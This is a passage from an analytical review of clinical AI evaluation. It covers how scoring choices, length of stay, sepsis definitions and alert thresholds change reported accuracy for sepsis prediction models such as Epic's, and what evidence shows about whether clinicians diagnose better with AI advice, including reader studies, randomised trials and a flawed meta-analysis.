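All three sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. A peak-score PPV is the chance that a patient who ever triggers an alert will develop sepsis. A continuous PPV is the chance that sepsis will follow within a few hours of a given alert, which is closer to what a nurse responding to that alert needs to know. A fixed-horizon result shows how early a model can detect sepsis, but clinicians cannot use it directly at the bedside because they do not know when onset will be.

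### How length of stay distorts the comparison

In the Berlin study, a US-trained model's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The researchers trained a neural network on the MIMIC-IV database and applied it unchanged to 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital from 2012 to 2021, of which 10.3% involved sepsis. Both figures come from continuous evaluation with a six-hour horizon, so the scoring method can't explain the fall. A different definition of sepsis might explain some of it, because the Berlin records had no culture results and the researchers had to infer infections from at least three days of antibiotics.

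When the researchers switched to a fixed six-hour horizon on the same Berlin patients, AUROC dropped further, to 0.61. Peak-score evaluation at first gave about the same AUROC as continuous evaluation, but its AUROC rose by 0.08 after they adjusted for how long each patient was observed.

This adjustment matters because a longer record has more chances to contain a high score. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance each hour of crossing the alert threshold through random variation. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% over 10 hours and 63% over 100 hours. In Berlin, patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than patients with sepsis had before onset. This inflated the highest scores of patients without sepsis and made the model look worse.

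Without onset matching, the researchers scored patients without sepsis shortly before they left intensive care, when most were stable. The model then only had to distinguish these patients from patients about to develop sepsis, which is easier than the task staff face. Researchers can correct for this by pairing each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and cutting off the first patient's record after as many hours as the second took to develop sepsis. On the US data, matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14.

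The Berlin researchers prefer continuous evaluation without matching because a hospital monitors patients until discharge. That is reasonable for estimating how a system will perform in use, but those easy final hours still raise the score. Matching lowered the continuous AUROC on the US data too, by 0.06.

They also extended the horizon to 100 hours to check what the model had learned. Early signs of sepsis are unlikely to be present four days ahead, and few doctors would act on a warning that early. At such long horizons, AUROC fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed higher on the US data. This suggests that the model was detecting general ill health, or habits of the American hospital, as well as sepsis.

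### Published models under stricter scoring

Most published sepsis models score well on the measures their developers chose. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a prediction interval from 0.660 to 0.983. The average was slightly higher for models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead (0.926) than for those that predicted it within four hours (0.894). Sepsis is unlikely to be easier to predict further ahead, and the Berlin model generally did better at shorter horizons. The difference between the averages is well within the uncertainty, and the two groups of studies probably differed in their patients and scoring methods.

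*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared results by scoring method across 91 studies. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions six hours before onset and 0.861 for predictions 12 hours before. It was 0.783 in external tests that used predictions from the whole stay.

That fall of about 0.10 combines the effects of a new hospital and stricter scoring. The medians also come from different sets of studies, so they don't show how much any one model lost. But the fall is in the direction the Berlin results on matching suggest. Only 54.9% of the studies scored the whole stay and reported measures of both ranking and the resulting alerts.

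Wang and colleagues measured alerts with the utility score, which fell much further, from a median of 0.381 in internal validation to −0.164 in external validation.

Reyna and colleagues devised the utility score for an international competition in 2019, because AUROC gives no credit for an early warning and doesn't count false alarms. A program has to decide for each hour whether to raise an alert. The rules then depend on whether the patient develops sepsis:

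| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | Small penalty | No penalty |
| From 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after | Reward, highest at 6 hours before | Penalty that grows from 6 hours before onset |
| Patient never develops sepsis | Small penalty for each hour | No penalty |

The evaluator adds up the points for all hours and patients, then rescales the total so that the best possible program scores 1 and a program that never raises an alert scores 0. A negative score therefore means that, by these rules, the hospital would have been better off with no alerts, because the program lost more points for false alarms than it gained for early warnings.

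The scoring rules involve a judgement about how many false alarms an early warning is worth. If a perfectly timed hour of warning earned one point and each hour of false alarms lost a twentieth of a point, 20 hours of false alarms would cancel out that point. Reyna and colleagues note that a hospital can change the point values to suit its priorities, and a model with a negative score might then have a positive one.

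The competition also suggests why the utility score falls so much further than AUROC. Teams could train their programs on data from two hospital systems, and the organisers tested them on patients from those two and a third. Programs with a high AUROC at either of the first two systems nearly always had a high AUROC at the third (a rank correlation of about 0.94). Utility scores at the first two systems had almost no correlation with those at the third (−0.03 and 0.01).

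A likely reason is that utility depends on the alert threshold. If a model's scores all run higher at a new hospital, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but a threshold chosen elsewhere triggers many more alerts. The hospital could recover some of the lost utility by choosing a new threshold, and could always bring utility back to zero by setting the threshold high enough to stop all alerts. A median utility of −0.164 is therefore good evidence against installing these models with their original settings, but weaker evidence that their scores contain no useful information.

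### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic health records serve about 41% of the US inpatient market, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model used logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs, with the same weights for every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

The best-known independent test, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUROC in that test was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

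Results at other hospitals were much the same. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, and got an average of 0.65. Nine of the sites belonged to one network, so they provide less independent confirmation than 11 unrelated sites would. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported poor results in two county emergency departments.

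The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which was one of its faults. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score rose after the doctor had started to act. If the patient met the formal definition of sepsis an hour later, the alert counted as a correct early prediction, although the doctor learned nothing new from it. Many definitions of sepsis also include antibiotics, so the inputs contained part of the outcome the model was meant to predict, as in the autism screening models.

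In a 2024 study at Michigan, Kamran and colleagues tested how much this mattered by using only the scores from before treatment began. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The scores therefore ranked patients slightly worse than chance (0.5) during the only period when a warning could have changed their treatment.

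### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and each hospital can adapt it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

The four-system study is the largest test of the second version so far. It covers 227,091 hospital and emergency department stays between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. All four systems had adapted the model to their own data. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients before onset.

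| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Stays with sepsis | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| Threshold (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity per prediction, 4 hours | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
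| PPV per prediction, 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

"Per stay" means the peak-score method, and "per prediction" means continuous evaluation with a four-hour horizon. Between an eighth and a quarter of the flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of onset.

Most of the gap between these PPVs comes from how the scores are counted. Patients are scored every 15 minutes, so a patient who develops sepsis has at most 16 scores in the four hours before onset. A patient without sepsis who stays three days has 288, and none of them can count as a correct alert. The researchers calculate that staff would deal with 24 to 69 high scores for each one that sepsis followed within four hours. This range overstates the number of interruptions, because a score that stays high for an afternoon counts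 many times, and a hospital wouldn't normally alert staff every 15 minutes.

A hospital like Michigan's would miss many more of its patients with sepsis if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. Copying Michigan's threshold of 14 would give a hospital like Emory's many more false alarms. The thresholds differed this much even though every hospital had adapted the model to its own patients.

A higher AUROC did not always mean a higher PPV. The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than at Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common at Oregon. The model ranked patients least accurately at Michigan and Oregon, where all the patients came from large referral hospitals with complicated cases. More of the sepsis at these two sites began after patients had left the emergency department, when it is harder to predict.

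The sensitivity of 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. With those cases included, the model gave advance warning for at most 42% of Michigan's patients with sepsis (60% of the remaining 70%). The model has little time to predict sepsis in someone who has it within an hour of arriving, but a hospital should know that the alert won't help these patients.

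### Warnings before clinicians suspect sepsis

The second version does much better than the first on the test that exposed the problem with antibiotics. In the four-system study, researchers recalculated AUROC per stay using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests a doctor was already considering sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged ahead of their doctors, the median lead was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan.

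The study of sepsis definitions mentioned above tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, with mixed results. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, using only scores from before cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUROC, but using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The latter restriction also raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that it changed the mix of patients in the analysis. The lactate result weakens the study's conclusion that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis.

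The second version also outperformed the first at all four systems and every threshold. The first version's AUROC per stay ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The comparison favours the second version somewhat, because only its alerts were visible to staff. If those alerts prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, more of its flagged patients would have met the definition of sepsis. The researchers found no change in the overall rate of sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

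The second version performed about as well as Epic had reported. Epic's AUROCs were between 0.83 and 0.86, near the middle of the range at the four systems. Its figures for the first version had been far higher than other hospitals achieved, so local adaptation and the removal of earlier faults seem to have helped. The study can't separate their effects, because none of the four systems ran the new model without adapting it.

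### Why the Tufts result is so much lower

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tests the unadapted second version at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. It covers 31,951 stays from August to October 2024, when staff could not see the scores. The alert threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
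|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction, 8 hours | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, alerts muted for 8 hours | 0.53 | – | – |

The researchers calculated the per-patient figure from the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. They argue that this method makes the model look better than it is. The analysis leaves out a false alarm two days before onset, because it falls outside the eight hours. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alarm, as half of them left within 4.7 hours. Length of stay therefore distorted the result at Tufts in the opposite direction from Berlin, where patients without sepsis had the longer records.

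Tufts's per-prediction AUROC of 0.62 is far below the 0.75 to 0.86 at the four health systems. Tufts had not adapted the model to its own patients, which may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Tufts's per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was in the middle of the range for hospitals that had adapted the model.

The Tufts researchers' averaging method probably matters more. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, comparing patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The usual method pools all predictions, so it also compares one patient's second hour with another's third day.

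Pooling raises a model's AUROC if the model gives higher scores to patients who have just arrived. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. A useless program that gave every patient a high score for the first 12 hours and a low score afterwards would have a pooled AUROC above 0.5, because sepsis is more common early in a stay. In an hour-by-hour analysis, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, since all patients would have the same score at any given hour. Pooling raised the AUROC of the pneumonia model in the previous section in a similar way, because that model's scores partly reflected which hospital the patient was in.

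The Epic model's scores follow this pattern. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Part of the model's pooled AUROC elsewhere may therefore come from the timing of its scores. Nobody has published both calculations for the same hospital, so the size of this effect is unknown. The Tufts researchers also measured organ damage with a simpler score, quick SOFA, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

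The hour-by-hour figure is more relevant to a doctor choosing which of several newly admitted patients to see first, because those patients are all at about the same point in their stay. The pooled figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how well one threshold works across all its patients at all times.

### Muting repeated alerts

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it appears so that staff don't keep receiving the same warning. This greatly reduces the number of alerts. In the Berlin study, a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis. In a unit with 20 such patients, that is 11 false alarms an hour. Muting for four hours reduced the rate to 0.14 per patient, or about three an hour for the unit.

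Muting doesn't make the remaining alerts more reliable. Alarms for patients with sepsis fell in almost the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour. Researchers in the four-system study also simulated muting for eight hours and found far fewer alerts, but the PPV was still low.

At Tufts, muting lowered the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. According to the researchers, this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, which mutes the alerts closer to onset. In the invented example, if Patient A's score had reached 31 at hour 4 and the hospital had muted alerts for four hours, no alert could have appeared from hour 5 to hour 8. An evaluator with a four-hour horizon would have counted one false alarm and no correct alerts.

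Yet the staff would have received a warning about patient A five hours before onset. If they examined the patient and kept watching, the muted alerts would have added little. If they dismissed the first alert and relied on the system to warn them again, muting could have delayed treatment. The AUROC of 0.53 doesn't distinguish these possibilities, so it is better evidence that muting is risky than that the alert has no value. A hospital can reduce that risk by letting a muted alert return if the score rises sharply.

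### When a per-stay figure is the right one

Some uses of a sepsis score require one decision per patient. For example, a hospital might put everyone who crosses the threshold on a watch list that a nurse reviews each shift. The hospital then needs to know how many patients will be on the list and how many of them will develop sepsis, which per-stay scoring measures. In the four-system study, the list would have included between four and eight patients for each one who developed sepsis. That may be acceptable if a review takes a few minutes, but much less so if every patient on the list gets antibiotics.

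The Berlin researchers accept peak scores as a useful summary if the evaluator matches the lengths of stay and counts only alerts within a clinically useful period, such as the 12 hours before onset. The Tufts researchers also recommend keeping per-patient results and reporting per-prediction results alongside them. Per-prediction results, however, depend on the prediction horizon. At Michigan, extending it from four to 12 hours reduced the number of high scores per correct one from 69 to 35, with no change to the model or the threshold.

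### What counts as sepsis, and in whom

The definition of sepsis can change the result as much as the scoring method can. The Mass General Brigham study compares three definitions using the same scores from 198,494 hospital stays in 2024. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had also used to train the model. US hospitals report their quality of care using SEP-1, which combines older criteria for inflammation with organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health statistics, requires longer treatment with antibiotics.

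| Definition | Stays with sepsis | AUROC per stay | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The study describes performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the precision–recall area but not of AUROC. Guessing would give a precision–recall area about equal to the prevalence, and Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many patients as SEP-1. The model's area was 13 times that of guessing for SEP-1, eight times for Sepsis-3 and six times for the Adult Sepsis Event, which is the same order as for AUROC. The model may do best on SEP-1 because that definition relies heavily on abnormal vital signs and blood results, which the model receives directly.

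Sepsis alerts tend to look most accurate when researchers use billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.87 across 36 studies, but 0.93 in those that used billing codes. Coders can only record what doctors wrote down, so the coded cases are probably the more obvious ones. One hospital that used billing codes reported an AUROC of 0.83 for the first Epic model, compared with the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found at Michigan using a definition based on SEP-1.

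The choice of patients matters just as much. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the stays were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Including them makes it easier to rank patients by risk, as it may have done for Sepsis Watch. AUROC was 0.89 for the whole group but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. At the threshold that worked best for these admitted patients, the model flagged 36% of them, and about one in five of the flagged patients had sepsis.

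## Do clinicians diagnose better when the system advises them?

Most of the accuracy figures so far are for programs tested without a clinician. In a hospital, a clinician weighs the program's output against everything else they know about the patient, then decides. The patient's care depends on that decision, which can be more or less accurate than the program's output.

### Why an accurate system may not make its user accurate

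Suppose a program reads 100 X-rays and is right about 90 of them. A doctor reading the same X-rays alone is right about 80, including 74 that the program also gets right and six that it gets wrong. The doctor then reads them with the program's advice and corrects eight mistakes. But the doctor rejects correct advice in eight other cases, and drops three correct answers because the program gives a different one.

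| | Correct when the program is right (90 cases) | Correct when the program is wrong (10 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Doctor with advice | 82 | 3 | 85 |
| Doctor who always follows the advice | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Doctor who is swayed only by correct advice | 90 | 6 | 96 |

The program is the same in every row, yet the number of correct diagnoses ranges from 80 to 96. No real doctor could match the last row, because that would require knowing exactly when the program is wrong.

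The benefit also depends on how often the program is right. The advice improved this doctor's answer in 9% of the cases where it was correct and made it worse in 30% of the cases where it was wrong. If both rates stayed the same, the advice would do more harm than good once the program's accuracy fell below about 77%. A program that lost 13 points of accuracy at a new hospital, as some do, would no longer help this doctor.

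### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice even when it is wrong. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, measured both errors in one experiment. They gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 written cases based on real patients, with two minutes for each. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw a program's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers had picked the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis for eight of the 16.

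| Share of correct answers | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the list was right | 84% | about 73% |
| Cases where the list was wrong | 31% | 39% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The list seems to have helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. With only 11 physicians in each group, neither difference was statistically significant.

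Physicians who had the list left out the correct diagnosis in 14 of the 88 answers where the list contained it (16%). In 26 of all 176 answers (15%), they wrote down only wrong diagnoses from the list. They would have made some of those mistakes without the list, so the eight-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the harm.

The program in this experiment was wrong half the time, which made it a severe test. If its list had been right in 80% of cases and the physicians had reacted in the same way, it would have raised their accuracy by about seven points. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how physicians respond to advice than of how much a good program would help them.

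A program's errors can mislead specialists too. Yun, Choi and colleagues had nine doctors read brain scans from 296 patients with and without a program designed to detect bleeding (*Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*, 2023). One scan had a faint bright patch, an artefact caused by the skull, which three doctors reported as a bleed without the program. The program gave a 66% probability of bleeding, and six doctors, including a neuroradiologist, reported a bleed when they used it. On another scan, six of the nine missed a small bleed without the program, and all six corrected themselves after seeing its output.

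The corrections outnumbered the new mistakes. Average accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.0%, while the program alone scored about 96% at its standard threshold. The doctors and the program together did slightly better than either alone, which can happen when they make different mistakes and the doctors catch some of the program's.

### Reviews of clinicians with and without a system

How often does this work? The main early evidence is the review of 37 imaging studies already mentioned for their high risk of bias. The studies were small, with a median of four clinicians, each of whom read a median of 123 cases. They reported 107 results with a test of statistical significance:

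| Measure | Improved | No change or unclear | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement between clinicians | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| PPV | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Specificity | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| All ten measures reviewed | 54 | 49 | 4 |

Agreement between clinicians improved most consistently, but agreement does not measure accuracy, because doctors who all follow the same program will agree more often even when the program is wrong.

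The reviewers looked separately at six studies in representative settings, where the patients were an ordinary sample and the doctors had the usual clinical information. Of the 20 results, 16 showed no significant difference and 4 showed an improvement. The reviewers concluded that no robust evidence showed the systems improved diagnosis in such settings.

That finding covers a narrow range of systems. All six studies were about breast cancer, and four of them tested SecondLook or a similar older product, ImageChecker. None had more than six readers. The result is much more informative about that generation of mammography software than about current programs or other diseases.

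Clinicians also overrode at least some of the program's advice in 26 of the 27 studies where the reviewers could compare the program alone with clinicians using it. The remaining study was unclear. Clinicians using the program scored higher than the program alone in 45 of 75 comparisons and lower in 25, though hardly any of these differences had been tested for significance.

A later meta-analysis is more favourable. *Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics* (2023) covers studies of deep learning published from January 2012 to December 2021. Of 48 eligible studies, 25 gave enough data to pool:

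| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% | 88% |
| Specificity | 86% | 88% |

In a clinic where five in 1,000 people have cancer, the same improvement would mean about one extra cancer found and 80 fewer false alarms for every 4,000 people. The gains varied by type of image. Sensitivity rose from 80% to 94% for endoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths with a camera, but only from 81% to 86% for magnetic resonance imaging.

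The pooled estimate looks more precise than it is because the meta-analysis treated the 94 sets of results from the 25 studies as independent, although many must have shared the same readers or images. With one set per study, sensitivity still rose from 86% to 89% and specificity from 88% to 91%, but with a wider margin of error. All but one of the 48 studies were retrospective.

The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The earlier one counted statistically significant results, and small studies often miss real improvements. A study comparing two separate sets of 100 cancers would detect a true rise from 83% to 88% only about one time in six. Reading the same images twice makes a study more likely to detect a difference, but four readers are still too few to rule out a modest gain. The later review included only deep learning, so it left out much of the older software.

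### How far reader studies explain the difference

Most of this evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians judge a prepared set of cases with and without the system. These studies make the two conditions easy to compare, but they differ from clinical work in ways that can change how clinicians use the advice.

One such difference is the share of diseased cases. Almost half the scans that Yun and colleagues' readers saw (146 of 296) showed a bleed. With that mix, most of an accurate program's flags are right, so readers do well to trust them. Where the condition is rare and most flags are false, readers would soon learn to discount them. William Auffermann, a chest radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*, raised a similar concern that a high share of abnormal cases may alter how people read images.

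Readers probably also score lower unaided because they lack the usual clinical information, which leaves more room for a program to help. In a clinic, the doctor may already have the information that the program would supply.

A team in Seoul studied AI-assisted reading of emergency chest X-rays, first retrospectively and then in a randomised trial. Ridley's *AI may help improve sensitivity of ED chest x-ray reads* describes the retrospective study of more than 1,000 X-rays. A commercial program had an AUROC of 0.95, and the results suggested it could help trainee radiologists find more abnormalities. The trial, which Hwang, Goo and colleagues (2023) report in *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, included 3,576 emergency patients with acute breathing symptoms. Trainees who used a program had a sensitivity of 67.2%, against 66.0% for those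 without one. False alarms were also about equally common, at 19.3% and 18.5%.

The trial does not rule out a useful effect, because its confidence interval is compatible with sensitivity falling to about 58%, rising to about 74%, or anything in between. The two studies also measured different things. The retrospective study looked at abnormalities on the X-ray, while the trial used the diagnosis in the patient's record at least 30 days later. Some acute chest diseases may barely show on an X-ray, and no program could help a doctor see them there.

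Another trial at the same university hospital did find a benefit in live use. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* reports that Nam and colleagues randomised 10,476 adults who came for health check-ups. Radiologists found lung nodules that needed follow-up in 31 of 5,238 people with the program and 13 of 5,238 without it. They found cancerous nodules in eight people with it and none without it. The program did not increase false referrals.

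So programs can help clinicians with real patients as well as prepared cases, even when the condition is rare. One trial may have succeeded where the other failed because their tasks differed. Small nodules are easy to overlook on a healthy person's X-ray, and a program that checks every image equally thoroughly can point them out. In an emergency department, the doctor already knows that the patient is ill and has to work out why. Even so, reader studies probably exaggerate how much programs help.

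### A meta-analysis of randomised trials that misdescribes its studies

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) is a meta-analysis of what it describes as five randomised trials, with 12,657 participants. It reports that accuracy was 0.182 standard deviations higher with a system than without one. If doctors alone were right 60% of the time, that would correspond to about 68% with the system.

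The confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.362, so it barely excludes zero. Without the study that showed the largest benefit, the estimate falls to 0.143 and is no longer statistically significant. The prediction interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.60, so in some settings the advice could make doctors less accurate.

Those cautions, which the meta-analysis itself gives, are not its main problem. Its descriptions of all five studies conflict with the published accounts of them:

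| Study | Described in the meta-analysis as | Published account |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 7,200 patients having chest X-rays at ten hospitals | Nine doctors reading brain scans from 296 patients |
| Nam and colleagues | 2,289 patients at three hospitals | 10,476 people at one screening centre |
| Hwang and colleagues | 2,450 patients at several hospitals | 3,576 patients at one hospital |
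| Harada and colleagues | 58 physicians at several centres | 22 physicians at one centre |
| Homayounieh and colleagues | 660 participants in the US, Iran and India | Nine radiologists reading 100 chest X-rays |

The meta-analysis describes Yun and colleagues' study as being about chest X-rays, but the study's title in the reference list is about bleeding in the brain. The total of 12,657 participants also combines physicians and patients.

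The study whose removal makes the result non-significant does not appear to be a randomised trial. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Chest X-ray Model on Human Nodule Detection Accuracy*, Homayounieh, Digumarthy and colleagues (2021) chose X-rays to cover a range of difficulty. Radiologists from Germany and the United States read each one with and without an AI program, at least a month apart. Accuracy rose by 6.4% with the program, a fair result for a reader study but little evidence of how much the program helps in live use.

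The meta-analysis also contains doubtful arithmetic. It includes five studies but lists four in radiology, one in emergency medicine and one in general medicine, which makes six. It gives an average effect of 0.562 for three chest X-ray studies, and the same value for Homayounieh and colleagues' study alone, which is the largest effect it reports for any study. The average could be that high only if all three studies had the same effect.

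The overall average effect of 0.182 is also hard to reconcile with the results it combines. The four deep-learning studies average 0.381, and Harada and colleagues' study has an effect of 0.022. Harada and colleagues' study would need about 55% of the weight to produce the overall average, although it is by far the smallest study in the meta-analysis's own count.

The pooled figure should therefore not count as evidence for or against these systems. The five original studies are more useful. Two tested a program on live patients, and one found a clear benefit. The other three used prepared cases, and two of them found a benefit.

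### Less experienced clinicians

Clinicians with less experience tend to gain more from the advice. The review of 37 studies found this pattern in the 19 that allowed a comparison, and Homayounieh and colleagues found that sensitivity improved by 12% for junior radiologists and 9% for senior ones. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* describes an Australian study in which accuracy rose by 5.9% overall and by 11.8% among senior resident medical officers, who benefited most.

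Part of the reason is that less experienced doctors have more mistakes to correct. Yun and colleagues' results allow a rough check:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the program | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who were not radiologists | 91.9% | 95.0% | 39% |
| General radiologists | 94.6% | 97.4% | 52% |
| Neuroradiologists | 97.6% | 98.6% | 43% |

The doctors outside radiology had the largest gain in accuracy, but the program removed a similar share of errors in all three groups. The neuroradiologists' gain was too small to be statistically significant.

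Less experienced doctors may also be more likely to accept wrong advice. In Harada and colleagues' experiment, 25% of interns' answers contained only wrong diagnoses from the program's list, compared with 9% of fully trained physicians' answers. A hospital that gives a program to its most junior staff may therefore see the most benefit if the program is accurate there, and the most harm if it isn't.

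### Advice before the doctor has formed an opinion

In 25 of the 37 imaging studies, the doctor read the image first and saw the program's output afterwards. Those studies reported improvements more often than the ones that showed the output from the start. The order may matter because a doctor who has already formed an opinion can check the advice against it.

For patients who describe symptoms, early advice may work better. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) tested a program that listed possible diagnoses as soon as a general practitioner (GP) entered the reason for the visit. The list was meant to bring other diagnoses to mind before the GP settled on one and looked only for supporting evidence. In a mock surgery, 34 GPs each saw 12 actors playing patients, six without the program and, on a later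 day, six with it. With the program, correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and appropriate treatment decisions from 59.3% to 66.2%. Neither the length of consultations nor the number of tests ordered increased significantly.

This test was more realistic than one using written cases, but its design may have made the program look better than it would in practice. Academic GPs had helped to write the lists of suggestions for these particular scenarios, so the lists were probably better than those a program would produce for ordinary patients.

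The session with the program also always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no significant trend within either session, but they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 10% with each patient in the first. Over six patients, that would compound to a 77% increase in the odds, more than the 41% increase they credit to the program. The estimate is uncertain, and the improvement might not have lasted until the second session.

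### Breast screening

The strongest evidence that a program can help in practice comes from breast screening, although several large studies of screening populations found little or no benefit from older mammography software.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a newer program in a different role. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the program assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious findings for them, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

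Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the program or to standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting them reduces the verification bias described earlier. The rates are from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the sensitivity and specificity from Diagnostic Imaging (2026):

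| | With the program | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the program did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more. According to ReachMD, the rate was 12% lower with the program, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The program met the trial's criterion because the upper limit was just below 20%, but the trial did not prove that the program reduces interval cancers.

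The radiologists also had 44% less screen reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, which reports 29% more cancers detected with no increase in false positives. For a screening service short of radiologists, the same safety with much less work is a substantial benefit in itself.

The benefit of the extra detections to the women is less certain. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with the program (about 340, compared with 260 without it), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The difference in sensitivity doesn't separate these two groups, because finding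 a cancer of either kind raises sensitivity.

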